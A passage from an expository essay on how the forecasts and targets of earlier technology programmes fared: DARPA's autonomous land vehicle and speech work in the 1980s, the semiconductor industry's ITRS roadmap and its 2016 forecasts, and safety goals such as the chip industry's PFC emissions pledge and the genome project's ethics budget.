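By 1987 the vehicle was behind schedule, though not hopelessly so for a machine that nobody had built before. The size of the delay depends on how speed was expected to rise between the targets of 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h in 1990. If the planners expected a constant growth rate, about 52% a year, the vehicle should have reached 23 km/h in 1987, and its actual 20 km/h was about four months late. If they expected the same gain of 14 km/h every year, it should have reached 38 km/h and was about 15 months late.

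The off-road speeds appear to have met the target, with some reservations. The vehicle finished only about three quarters of its cross-country runs, and the engineers picked routes without obstacles too small for it to detect. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, so the 1989 target amounted to matching a human driver's speed.

The hard part was getting the vehicle to detect the road. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, mud and low autumn sun reflecting off pebbles all caused errors. The University of Maryland wrote a series of road-finding programs. The first sometimes produced a road shape that folded back under itself. The second worked only on flat ground, the third could handle hills but not bends, and the fourth ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

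The milestones made this worse. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, then added about 20% to their answers. They protested, and he settled for something in between. DARPA also added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first planned one. Martin Marietta could not wait for new research, so it bought off-the-shelf parts and tuned the software to pass the next test. The contracts for the research meant for use in the vehicle came even later, some in August 1985.

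Researchers were also meant to try out their ideas on the vehicle, but it was usually busy. The company ran more than 400 tests in two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that much of the company's effort went into "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. The engineers were now working to meet milestones that no longer measured progress towards a vehicle that could see.

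A panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project in November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration. DARPA then abandoned the remaining milestones, and it cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the army, the supposed customer, had shown little interest. One officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target. The vehicle was therefore never fairly tested against the 80 km/h goal set for it.

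### ALVINN and the cost of fixing the method

Another vehicle passed that speed a year after the target date. It used ALVINN, short for "autonomous land vehicle in a neural network", which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. It learns from examples as a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections. ALVINN received camera images of the road while a person drove, and the procedure adjusted the network until its steering matched the driver's. In a version from the early 1990s, the camera image was only 30 by 32 pixels, and a handful of units in the middle layer connected it to 30 possible steering directions.

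This removed much of the work that had slowed the Maryland team. Nobody had to decide in advance whether edges, colours or painted lines mattered on a given road, because the network learned to use whichever features helped it copy the driver. According to the National Research Council, ALVINN raised road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h in 1991.

A group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached even higher speeds with a different approach. Before its programme ended in 1989, its vehicle drove at 100 km/h on the autobahn using simple detectors for road edges and markings. The vehicle's 12 small computers together handled about 120 million instructions a second. DARPA had estimated that a vision system for speeds up to 60 km/h would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and the lower figure is about 80 times what the Munich vehicle used.

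The American plan was therefore quite good as a forecast that some robot vehicle would drive at 80 km/h on a road by about 1990, but it was wrong about how this would be done. It assumed that the laboratory methods of 1983 would be scaled up, which implied a navigation system with 6,500 hand-written rules and enormous computers. The plan would have badly misled a chip maker or ministry that used it to decide what hardware robot vehicles would need.

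The comparison makes the rivals look somewhat better than they were. The Munich vehicle couldn't detect obstacles, and dirt or puddles over the road edge could confuse it. ALVINN followed roads, while DARPA's vehicle also had to plan routes, avoid objects and cross open country.

DARPA did not turn down a finished neural network either. The National Research Council says that ALVINN stayed out of the army vehicle "because of timing". A practical way to train such networks became widely known only in 1986, three years after the plan, so planners in 1983 could not have been expected to choose it. They could have left room to change methods later, but Martin Marietta's schedule had almost none.

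Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had worried from the start that the main vehicle would be too busy with demonstrations to serve researchers. In 1985 he backed Carnegie Mellon's offer to build two test vans for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts left the university with one, called Navlab, but its researchers could run it slowly, let it fail and change the software as they liked. This cheap van, which had no public deadlines, did more for autonomous driving than the main vehicle with its detailed timetable. Roland and Shiman note that Navlab's successor used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted.

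### Speech recognition and the Pilot's Associate

The speech researchers had detailed targets too, and mostly met them. DARPA set these four, by fiscal year:

- 1986: 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise
- 1988: sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with some adjustment to the speaker, in low noise
- 1989: connected speech from any speaker with 200 words, in severe noise and under high stress
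- 1992: sentences from any speaker with 10,000 words and natural grammar, in moderate noise

By 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy, according to the Good Science Project, an American group concerned with how governments fund research. This met the second target about a year early. Roland and Shiman say that systems meeting the 10,000-word target were running by the end of the programme, and that the speech work exceeded its numerical targets. However, the targets did not include a maximum error rate, so a system could meet them while getting one word in ten wrong, which would make it frustrating to use for dictation.

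DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 for lack of progress, but a change in method later made it work. The 1983 plan discussed matching sounds against stored templates and writing rules for how sounds behave, whereas the systems that succeeded relied much more on statistics. They used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to belong to a given word, and chose between candidate words using counts of which words tend to follow each other. For example, if "turn" is followed by a sound that could be "right" or "write", the program picks "right" because "turn right" is more common in its counts.

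The speech targets specified a vocabulary, a kind of speaker and a level of noise, and researchers could meet them by any method. The vehicle also had outcome targets, but one company had to meet them every few months on a single machine. A speech group could much more easily abandon its approach and start again.

DARPA dropped targets that nobody could reach, including one for machine vision. Under the 1983 plan, vision systems were to carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992. DARPA left this goal out when it planned the second half of the programme in 1987.

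The Pilot's Associate had closer ties to its customer than the land vehicle did. The air force took over most of the planning. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, which led the two main contracts from 1986, each agreed to cover half the cost of development, hoping the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. The design had five expert systems to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot.

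In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The system identified a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The team wasn't worried, because it expected faster parallel computers by about 1990. The Good Science Project says that computing did improve about as quickly as the planners had assumed. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the air force hoped to have the system helping pilots on missions within about three years of the first demonstration. By about 1991 it was clear that the developers would never finish it.

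The Pilot's Associate failed differently from ICOT's project. Computers became as fast as forecast, the air force wanted the system and the demonstrations worked, yet it never entered service. Some of what Lockheed learned about coordinating several expert systems went into later projects, so the plan had some value as research, but it achieved very little if it was a promise to the air force.

The navy got more out of its battle-management system. The developers set up a test version near the Pacific Fleet's operations centre in Hawaii and fed it the same data as the headquarters received. Naval officers used it, said what was wrong with it and received improved versions. The navy also wrote the requirements itself, so DARPA didn't have to guess in 1983 what a fleet commander would want years later. Roland and Shiman judge the system the most successful of the original applications.

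## The semiconductor roadmap, 1992 to 2016, and its successors

The navy got a useful battle-management system in the 1980s partly because it wrote the requirements itself. Chip makers and their suppliers went further by writing a roadmap for their own use and revising it for more than twenty years. They forecast the size of chip features quite well, but in 2001 they overestimated 2016 processor speeds about sevenfold.

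### From a national roadmap to an international one

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in the world chip market. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, responded with joint research and, in 1992, a roadmap. The association worried that companies were duplicating each other's research and might fail to keep up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* studied the published editions of the roadmap to find out whether they had helped the industry.

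The association published further national editions in 1994 and 1997. By then chip makers had factories in several regions and their suppliers sold worldwide, so in April 1998 the association invited the industries of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Together they produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). *A power-constrained MPU roadmap for the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* (Jeong and Kahng, 2009) reports that the roadmap was fully revised in odd-numbered years and updated in even-numbered years.

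For the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), 839 volunteers worked in twelve groups. More than half came from chip makers, and 185 came from equipment and materials suppliers. Each group covered one subject, such as testing, environment and safety, or lithography (printing circuit patterns with light). A central committee first drew up tables of the main figures. The groups then worked out what machines, materials and designs those figures would require, and the committee checked the groups' tables for contradictions between them.

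The tables covered 15 years, with a column for every year up to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Each date was the year one company first shipped 10,000 chips a month, with a second following within three months. The dates therefore described the industry's leaders, and most companies would reach the same stage later or never.

The committee coloured each figure by how ready the industry was to achieve it. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what the figure required. People in the industry called a run of red cells the "red brick wall". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a talk on the 2001 edition, also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

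Kyu explains that how far away each date was also suggested who should pay for the work. Companies were expected to fund their own work on the next two generations of technology. The whole research community would share the cost of the two after that, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead work on the fifth.

It's hard to say whether the figures were forecasts or targets. The 2001 edition calls them the "best current estimate" of what the industry would need, but also a challenge to stay on Moore's law. Kahng, who worked on the roadmap for years, listed "predict vs. require" among its contradictions in his lecture *The Technology Roadmap* (2010). The figures were not commitments, because the roadmap did not require anyone to spend money on meeting them.

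### Half-pitch, nodes and Dennard scaling

A chip contains rows of parallel lines. The pitch is the width of one line plus the gap beside it, and the half-pitch is half of that. If the pitch is 44 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), the half-pitch is 22 nm. The ITRS used the half-pitch of DRAM, the working memory of computers, because memory chips had the most closely spaced lines.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Each node's half-pitch is about 0.7 times that of the node before it, so a circuit takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and twice as many transistors fit on the same chip. The 2001 edition named each node after its half-pitch: 130 nm in 2001, then 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm, the last in 2016.

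Shrinking transistors also used to make them faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor, the transistor needs half the area, switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many fit on the chip, so the chip's total power stays the same.

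The rule depends on lowering the voltage, which became difficult in the early 2000s. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, and a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. The insulating layer under the gate was also becoming so thin that current leaked through it. If engineers shrink a transistor and run it faster at the same voltage, it uses as much power as before. Each node doubles the number of transistors on a chip, so the chip's power doubles too.

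### The 2001 forecasts for 2016

The 2001 edition is a good test because its last column has come due and its figures are precise.

| | Forecast for 2016 | Chips in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clock | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| Transistors on a high-performance processor | 8.8 billion on 310 mm² | 7.2 billion on 456 mm² (Intel's 22-core Xeon) |
| Half-pitch | 22 nm | about 18 to 20 nm in memory, 26 nm in Intel's processors |
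| Supply voltage of fast processors | 0.4 V | around 1 V |
| Bits on a memory chip | 64 billion | usually 8 billion |
| Wafer diameter | 450 mm | 300 mm |

The half-pitch forecast was excellent for a 15-year horizon. Memory makers were slightly ahead of it, and Intel was a little over a year behind.

The forecast for transistor count was also close. Intel's Xeon had 19% fewer transistors than forecast, a lag of about a year at the forecast pace of doubling every three years. But the chip was much larger than forecast, so its transistor density was 45% below the forecast, a lag of about two and a half years. The results also depend on which chip is compared. Nvidia's largest graphics processor of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm², which exceeded the forecast for count and was about 12% below the forecast for density.

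The forecast for wafer size failed completely. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips at once, and a 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. The 2001 edition forecast that manufacturers would be using 450 mm wafers by 2013. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) still listed them as a future step. Equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine for a few customers, and the main joint project to develop the new tools wound down around 2016.

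### How the clock forecast went wrong

A processor's clock sets how many steps it can take each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The 2001 edition gave a clock speed of 1.684 GHz for 2001 and forecast 28.751 GHz for 2016, a 17-fold increase, or about 21% a year.

The forecast was accurate for three years. Its figure for 2004 was 3.99 GHz, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz late that year. Clock speeds then almost stopped rising. In 2016 the fastest desktop processors still ran at about 4 GHz, although a few specialized chips, such as IBM's mainframe processors, reached 5 GHz or slightly more.

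By 2016, processor speed was 86% below the forecast. It had grown about 6% a year from the 2001 starting figure, instead of the forecast 21%. The 12-year error in timing is the most striking of the three, because processors in 2016 ran at the speed forecast for 2004.

The cause was heat. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) describes how Intel's Prescott processor reached the practical limit of 115 to 130 watts. Gargini worked on technology strategy at Intel, sat on the ITRS committee and chairs its successor, so this is an insider's account. Transistors kept getting faster, but designers couldn't use the extra speed without overheating the chip. From 2005 they instead put several slower processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps only programs that can divide their work between cores, and many can't easily do so.

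A software company that had relied on the clock-speed forecast in 2001 would have expected its existing programs to run almost three times as fast in 2010 as in 2004. But it would have had to rewrite them to use several cores to make them much faster.

### Why the roadmap recognized the power limit late

The 2001 edition's other projections gave reason to doubt its clock-speed forecast. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to the number of transistors, the capacitance of each (the charge it needs per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. The edition projected that between 2001 and 2016 the number of transistors would grow 32-fold and the clock speed 17-fold. Voltage would fall from 1.1 to 0.4 V, multiplying its square by 0.13. Under Dennard's rule, capacitance shrinks in proportion to the half-pitch, which would multiply it by 0.17. Together, these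 changes imply about a 12-fold increase in switching power.

32 × 0.17 × 0.13 × 17 ≈ 12

A processor that used 130 watts in 2001 would therefore need about 1,600 watts in 2016, but the limit in the edition's table was 288 watts. Within that limit, clock speed could rise only about threefold, to roughly 5 GHz.

That answer is close to the real figure partly by luck. Voltages stayed near 1 V, which made the problem worse, but large parts of a modern chip are idle at any moment, which made it easier. Designers could also have hoped for better circuits. Still, the calculation shows that the clock and power forecasts could both come true only with some large, unspecified improvement.

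The forecasters knew about the power problem. Gargini says engineers had predicted a limit as early as 1989, and the 2001 ITRS included a table on the "power management gap" in portable devices. According to Kahng, the same design working group set both the maximum clock speed and the total chip power.

One likely reason for the mistake is that the committee set its main figures in a way that suits a target better than a forecast. It based them partly on the business case for keeping up the industry's past rate of improvement, and it meant them to counteract the working groups' tendency to be too conservative.

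The clock forecast also seemed cautious at the time. Kahng's slides from 2002 show that clock speeds had been doubling every two years, or growing 41% a year. The 2001 edition forecast a doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five after that. Halving the growth rate probably looked like enough allowance for physical limits.

Later editions cut the forecast for clock growth much further. By 2009, about five years after clock speeds had stalled, Jeong and Kahng were describing a model that forecast processors under a fixed power limit. In the 2013 edition, power was "now the primary issue" for most uses of chips, and the forecast for clock growth was down to 4% a year. At that rate a clock would not double in speed in 15 years, whereas at 41% it would become about 180 times as fast. Power also came to constrain the plans for supercomputers.

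### Forecasts that were too slow

In the 1990s the roadmap instead underestimated how fast the industry would progress. The 1994 edition assumed that manufacturers would shrink chip features to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but they did so every two.

| Feature size | 1994 forecast | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
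| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 |

Within six years the industry was three years ahead of its plan. Competition explains much of this. According to the 2001 ITRS, companies often treated the roadmap's figures as targets to reach early, which quickly made parts of each edition obsolete. A company that planned a new factory around the 1994 dates would have opened it with outdated equipment.

The same edition was far too optimistic about memory. It forecast a DRAM chip with 64 billion bits by 2010, as the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* notes. Ordinary memory chips in 2010 held one to four billion bits, and Samsung didn't announce the first chip with 32 billion until 2023.

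The 1994 forecast assumed that memory per chip would quadruple every three years. Shrinking features to 0.7 times their previous size only doubles the number of bits in a given area, so the other doubling had to come from larger chips and more compact memory cells. By 2001, larger chips had become too expensive to print, and designers were finding fewer ways to save space within a cell. The forecast underestimated how fast features would shrink and overestimated how fast memory would grow, so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

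The 2001 edition assumed that the industry would go back to three years per node. Measured by half-pitch, this was about right.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The half-pitch forecast for 2016 came true even though the main new machine intended to print such small features arrived far too late. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, so manufacturers hoped to replace the 193 nm light they were using in the early 2000s with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Around 2001, EUV's developers expected it to be in factories later that decade.

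The expected arrival date of EUV kept changing. In the 2013 edition, EUV was still "the official hope of the industry", but its light sources were too weak. Each wafer therefore took longer to expose, so the machine processed fewer wafers an hour and each one cost more. The industry also lacked suitable light-sensitive coatings and flawless masks, the patterned plates that carry the circuit design. Gargini dates the introduction of EUV into manufacturing to 2017, and phones containing chips made with it went on sale in 2019.

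In the meantime, manufacturers extended the old method. They put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and printed dense patterns in several steps, each adding lines between the earlier ones. This was expensive and restricted what designers could draw, but it reached the half-pitch the roadmap required.

The roadmap could accommodate the delay because it set dates for results and left the method open. The 2001 edition lists possible solutions only as examples, and its editors said they didn't want to discourage other ideas. DARPA's speech-recognition targets in the 1980s had the same advantage. A company that had invested only in EUV for 2007 would still have been in trouble.

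### Whether frequent revision improved the forecasts

A new edition every two years should give readers better information as a date gets closer. Kyu's DRAM figures allow a check, because they give the area of one memory cell that each edition forecast for 2013. Taking the last edition's figure for its own year as the actual size gives the following errors.

| Edition | Cell area for 2013 (µm²) | Error |
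|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 | 13% too small |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 | 30% too large |
| 2009 | 0.0038 | 18% too small |
| 2011 | 0.0031 | 33% too small |
| 2013 | 0.0047 | – |

The forecast made 12 years ahead was the most accurate, and the one made two years ahead was the least. Kyu explains that a breakthrough in cell design around 2007 led the experts to speed up their forecasts too much. This shows that the newest edition wasn't always the safest to rely on, but it is only one row of a very large set of tables, so it doesn't show that revision usually made forecasts worse.

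Revision worked better for the clock speed forecasts, which were so far off that almost any correction helped. Readers could also compare editions, as with Japan's surveys, to see which figures kept changing. A supplier could have used this to decide where to avoid firm commitments.

### The case that the roadmap was useful

The roadmap gave the suppliers of a chip factory's machines and materials a shared date to work towards. In his 2010 lecture, Kahng described it as a way to synchronize many industries to a shared clock of nodes, or generations of chip technology. A date that was a year or two off still helped if all the suppliers planned around it and heard about any change to it at the same time.

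Equipment makers had a shared date for 450 mm wafers for more than a decade, but the transition failed because they had too little reason to invest. A common schedule can coordinate companies that already expect to profit, but it can't make an unprofitable investment worthwhile.

The strongest argument for the roadmap is probably its public list of unsolved problems. The 2001 edition identified the thin insulating layer under the gate as a serious obstacle and called for a switch around 2005 to a "high-k" material, which can be thicker and so leak less while having the same electrical effect. It also called for new transistor shapes by about 2007, including the FinFET, whose current-carrying channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control it from several sides.

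According to Gargini, high-k materials went into manufacturing in 2007 and FinFETs in 2011. The edition's forecast dates were two and four years too early, but it identified the right problems and types of solution. It wrongly predicted that low-power chips for portable devices would need high-k materials first; Intel introduced the materials in fast processors.

Kyu found that solutions of this kind typically took 12 to 15 years to go from research to mass production. This is a good reason for a roadmap to look 15 years ahead, even if its dates are inaccurate. In the 2001 roadmap, the entries for memory cell size turned red 12 years out, in 2013. Researchers had a solution by 2007, and manufacturers got past that point on time.

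Gargini also links the list to specific spending. The American research consortium Sematech refused to build prototypes of the new transistors itself, but was persuaded to pay $12 million for a three-year contract with IMEC, then a little-known Belgian research centre, to demonstrate high-k materials on manufacturing equipment. At about the same time, governments were starting to put large sums into nanotechnology, including more than $400 million from the United States in 2001. The contract is good evidence that the list influenced a decision. The evidence that it influenced government spending is weaker, because nanotechnology had many other supporters.

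The third argument is that companies raced to beat the published dates. This made the roadmap less accurate and may have made it more useful, at least to customers who got better chips sooner. But the race may have had another cause. According to Gargini's own history, Intel decided in 1989, three years before the first roadmap, to introduce new technology faster, because it had lost the memory business to Japan and wanted to win in processors.

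### Criticisms

The most serious criticism is that the roadmap extended one exponential trend and then listed what was needed to continue it. The committee asked how to stay on Moore's law much more often than it asked whether another path would give customers more for their money. This approach worked while smaller transistors were also faster, cheaper and cooler, but it worked badly once shrinking them no longer brought all three benefits, as the clock forecast shows.

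The approach also led the roadmap to understate the importance of stacking, which fits more memory into a given area by building upwards. Stacked memory chips began to appear from about 2006. Critics complain that the roadmap did not anticipate them and had no real strategy for energy use or for building circuits in layers. The 2013 edition did forecast an era of "3D power scaling", but by then Samsung was already manufacturing flash memory with stacked cells.

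Node names are another problem. When Intel introduced its "22 nm" process in 2012, the tightest half-pitch of its wiring was about 40 nm. Judged by the name alone, the industry would seem to have beaten the 2001 forecast for 22 nm by four years. Gargini blames companies for choosing whatever definition suited them, and says the roadmap kept to the original one. By that definition, he puts the most advanced chips of 2023 at about 12 nm, when companies were advertising 5 and 3 nm. But the roadmap added to the confusion, because the node labels in its 2013 tables no longer matched any dimension on the chip, and readers had to find the real measurements in the rows below.

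Kyu adds that the roadmap left out the market. Its basic premise was that cheaper transistors would keep chip sales growing by about 17% a year, which would have multiplied them more than tenfold between 2001 and 2016. Sales in 2016 were only about two and a half times their 2001 level. The cost of a leading factory doubled roughly every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. A medium-sized company that tried to match the roadmap's pace could have gone bankrupt. Many such companies did better by giving up manufacturing and paying a specialist such as Taiwan's TSMC to make their chips.

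### What would have happened without it

Moore's law had already held for more than 25 years when the first roadmap came out. Someone in 1992 who extended the trend would have expected most of the progress that followed. On this view, the roadmap described progress that competition among Intel, Samsung and others would have produced anyway.

The opposing argument is that progress was getting harder. The 1994 edition reported that companies were cutting long-term research because it didn't pay quickly enough, and that universities could no longer afford modern equipment. Continuing the same trend may therefore have required more cooperation than before, and the roadmap was one way to organize it.

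The available evidence isn't enough to settle this. Almost every important chip-making country took part, so there is no similar industry without a roadmap to compare with. Kyu worked from the roadmap's own documents, which contain little about who paid for what, and concluded that the effect on research funding would have to be studied elsewhere. The 2001 edition says that the roadmap had improved investment decisions at all levels, but that is the opinion of its sponsors. Gargini, who claims that the industry achieved all the technical goals of 1998, helped to set those goals.

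The roadmap most likely helped suppliers coordinate and drew early attention to a few problems, especially the failing gate insulator. It probably didn't create Moore's law or keep it going on its own.

### Why it closed and what replaced it

By the early 2010s, fewer companies had reason to use the roadmap. Only a handful could afford the newest factories, and they could plan directly with their main suppliers. Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm designed their own chips and had others make them, so the needs of phones and data centres increasingly determined what the industry built. Gargini recalls that some people in the industry felt the ITRS was no longer necessary. The sponsors ended it after a last, reorganized edition dated 2015.

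In 2016 the engineers' association IEEE started the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), with support from groups in Japan and Europe. Many of the same experts stayed on, and the roadmap still looks 15 years ahead. It starts from what whole systems need, and its teams cover subjects such as data storage, quantum computing and autonomous machines as well as transistors. In its first edition, in 2017, the red cells for memory cell size began only four years ahead, compared with 12 years ahead in 2001.

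Other roadmaps have replaced parts of the old one. One covers packaging several chips into a single unit, which has become a major way to improve performance. In 2023 the American research consortium that grew out of the industry's response to Japan used government funding to publish another, on microelectronics and packaging.

The IRDS has less influence over manufacturers than the ITRS had. Gargini cites its million page visits by 2022, but these don't show whether readers acted on it. He also says that American officials adopted its proposals for how to organize the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body funded under the CHIPS Act of 2022. If he is right, this is a clear case of a roadmap's organizers changing a decision, but in 2025 the Commerce Department took back the money intended for the centre's operator.

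## How earlier technology programmes planned for safety, 1990 to 2013

The semiconductor roadmap also set goals for reducing the harm that chip factories do to workers and the environment. These goals are a safety provision, a part of a plan meant to find, prevent or limit harm from the technology it promotes. Two American research programmes of the same period, on the human genome and on nanotechnology, also had safety provisions. The chip industry reported cutting its emissions of some powerful greenhouse gases by three times as much as it had promised. The genome programme's ethics research helped shape later law but had little control over the science. The nanotechnology programme published safety plans that its reviewers found too vague to guide research.

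### The chip industry's promise on greenhouse gases

Chip makers use fluorinated gases to etch circuit patterns and clean their equipment. The industry calls these gases perfluorocompounds, or PFCs, and the best-known group is the perfluorocarbons. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, they have on average 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over 100 years and can stay in the air for 2,000 to 50,000 years.

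In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a group of the industry's national and regional trade associations, promised to cut its members' PFC emissions to at least 10% below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Environment, Safety, and Health* (2001) listed the goal as a voluntary agreement in its table of requirements, beside figures for water and energy.

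Cutting emissions to 10% below their 1995 level by 2010 meant preventing about 90% of the emissions otherwise expected that year, because chip production was growing fast. A chart in *Benefits of Established Industrial Partnerships*, by Fraust (2002), an industry environmental director, shows emissions growing by 16% a year if nobody acted. At that rate, they would have been about nine times as high in 2010 as in 1995.

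The council announced the result in 2011. Its members had cut emissions by 32%, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2012).

### Why the goal could be checked

The goal covered a single total, which the industry calculated by weighting each of the several gases its factories used by its warming effect and adding them up. A company could therefore start with whichever gas was cheapest to cut, and could use less of it, switch to another or destroy the waste. The roadmap's half-pitch figures had also left the method open.

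The goal also had a baseline and a date. The baseline needed adjusting for Korean and Taiwanese companies, which had used hardly any PFCs in 1995 and could not have cut 10% from that level. EPA's *International Activities* explains that Korea used 1997 instead, and Taiwan used an average of 1997 and 1999. These choices made the goal easier, but everyone knew about them well before 2010.

Finally, the companies reported their emissions in a common way. American companies had agreed with the EPA in the 1990s to estimate their emissions every year by a written method. Fraust's slides show that they also had to appoint a third party to collect and combine the figures. This let the public see the total without showing competitors any one company's data, which could reveal how it made its chips.

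But the goal applied to trade associations, not individual companies, so a company that did nothing could benefit from the others' efforts. It also didn't cover the whole world. Members made more than 90% of the world's chips when they set the goal, but in about 2004 *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production* (Bartos, Lieberman and Burton) projected that factories outside the agreement would have almost 20% of world capacity by 2005. If a company closed a plant in Texas and bought the same chips from a factory in a country outside the agreement, reported emissions would fall even if total emissions stayed the same.

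### Checking the reports against the air

The 32% figure comes from the companies' own estimates. Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, found a way to check such estimates independently. They measured CF4 and C2F6, two PFCs that come mainly from chip factories and aluminium smelters, in air from Australian smelters and from the chip-making countries of East Asia. Smelters emitted about 0.1 kg of C2F6 for every kilogram of CF4, while chip factories emitted about 0.4 kg.

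These ratios let us divide worldwide emissions between the two industries. Suppose the air gains 10 units of CF4 and 2.2 units of C2F6 in a year. If smelters had emitted all the CF4, there would be only 1 unit of C2F6. Each unit of CF4 from chip factories instead of smelters adds 0.3 units of C2F6, so the extra 1.2 units mean that chip factories emitted 4 of the 10 units of CF4.

Averaged over 1990 to 2010, the chip industry's emissions of CF4 appeared to be 3.6 times the reported figure, and its emissions of C2F6 2.4 times. The first ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 25 and the second from 0.88 to 8.4, so the industry may not have underreported C2F6. The measurements broadly agreed with the aluminium industry's reports until about 2001, which suggests that the method works.

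This doesn't show that the 32% cut was false. Kim and colleagues compared their measurements mostly with national inventories, because the council published only one total for all its gases. If companies underestimated their emissions by the same factor every year, the percentage cut would still be correct. The bigger worry is that the usual calculation assumed that equipment for destroying waste gas removed 90% of it, which was probably too optimistic. Factories installed more of this equipment over time, so the error would have made the cut look larger than it was. But the gap between reports and measurements peaked in 2002 and then narrowed, which fits a real improvement later in the decade.

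The industry made checking difficult. According to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where several of the researchers worked, chip companies treated their use of these gases as a trade secret and were less forthcoming than the aluminium producers. The industry's own totals could also be wrong. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes*, one region submitted faulty data in a later year. The council had reported a slight rise in emissions per unit of silicon, but the corrected figures showed a 7.1% fall since 2010.

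### Weaker goals after 2010

For its next goal, the council switched to measuring emissions per square centimetre of silicon. Members would apply the best available practices in new factories, and they expected this to cut the figure by 30% between 2010 and 2020. The actual cut was 22.9%, according to I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic* (2021). The new goal covered more factories, including those that members ran outside their home regions, but it no longer limited total emissions. With a 22.9% cut per square centimetre, total emissions still rise if the industry processes over 30% more silicon.

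The current goal, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2026), is a "reduction rate" of 85% by 2030, compared with 82.6% in 2022. If this is the share of potential emissions that factories prevent, the share that escapes would fall by about a seventh, from 17.4% to 15%. Total emissions could again rise with production. All three goals have a number and a date, but only the first limited the total amount of gas released.

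### The roadmap's other safety goals

Most of the roadmap's safety chapter was less precise. The 2001 edition called for quick ways to assess new chemicals, safer equipment and factories that produced no waste. It set some numerical targets for resources, such as cutting electricity use per square centimetre of silicon from 0.5–0.7 kilowatt-hours to 0.3–0.4 by 2007, both for the machines and for the buildings around them. That is a cut of about 40% between the midpoints. The council later reported that electricity use fell by 36% between 2001 and 2011, water use by 45% and waste by 44%. If the electricity figures are comparable, the industry made most of the planned saving but took much longer than planned.

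Ten years later, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Environment, Safety, and Health* (2011) called many of the chapter's earlier goals "essentially place-holding". These goals were for steady percentage improvements, sometimes from baselines that nobody had yet established, and companies were already making such improvements. The editors kept the PFC goal but removed most of the others. In many cells they wrote instead that a proper goal and a way to measure it were still needed. This admission came almost two decades after the first roadmap.

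The PFC goal also had a stronger motive behind it. The 2011 chapter explains that the industry had to keep emissions down partly so that it could go on using the gases, for which it had no good substitutes in etching. Companies had seen governments phase out another group of gases, the CFCs, to protect the ozone layer. The roadmap probably added little pressure, because it copied the goal from the council's agreement, but it showed equipment suppliers that their customers would need cleaner machines.

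### The Human Genome Project's budget for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, instead reserved money for work on ethical, legal and social questions. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, announced this plan in 1988, when he had just taken charge of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH and the Department of Energy, which ran the American project together, set aside 3 to 5% of their yearly genome budgets for this work. In 1993 Congress required the NIH to spend at least 5%. The programme became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications".

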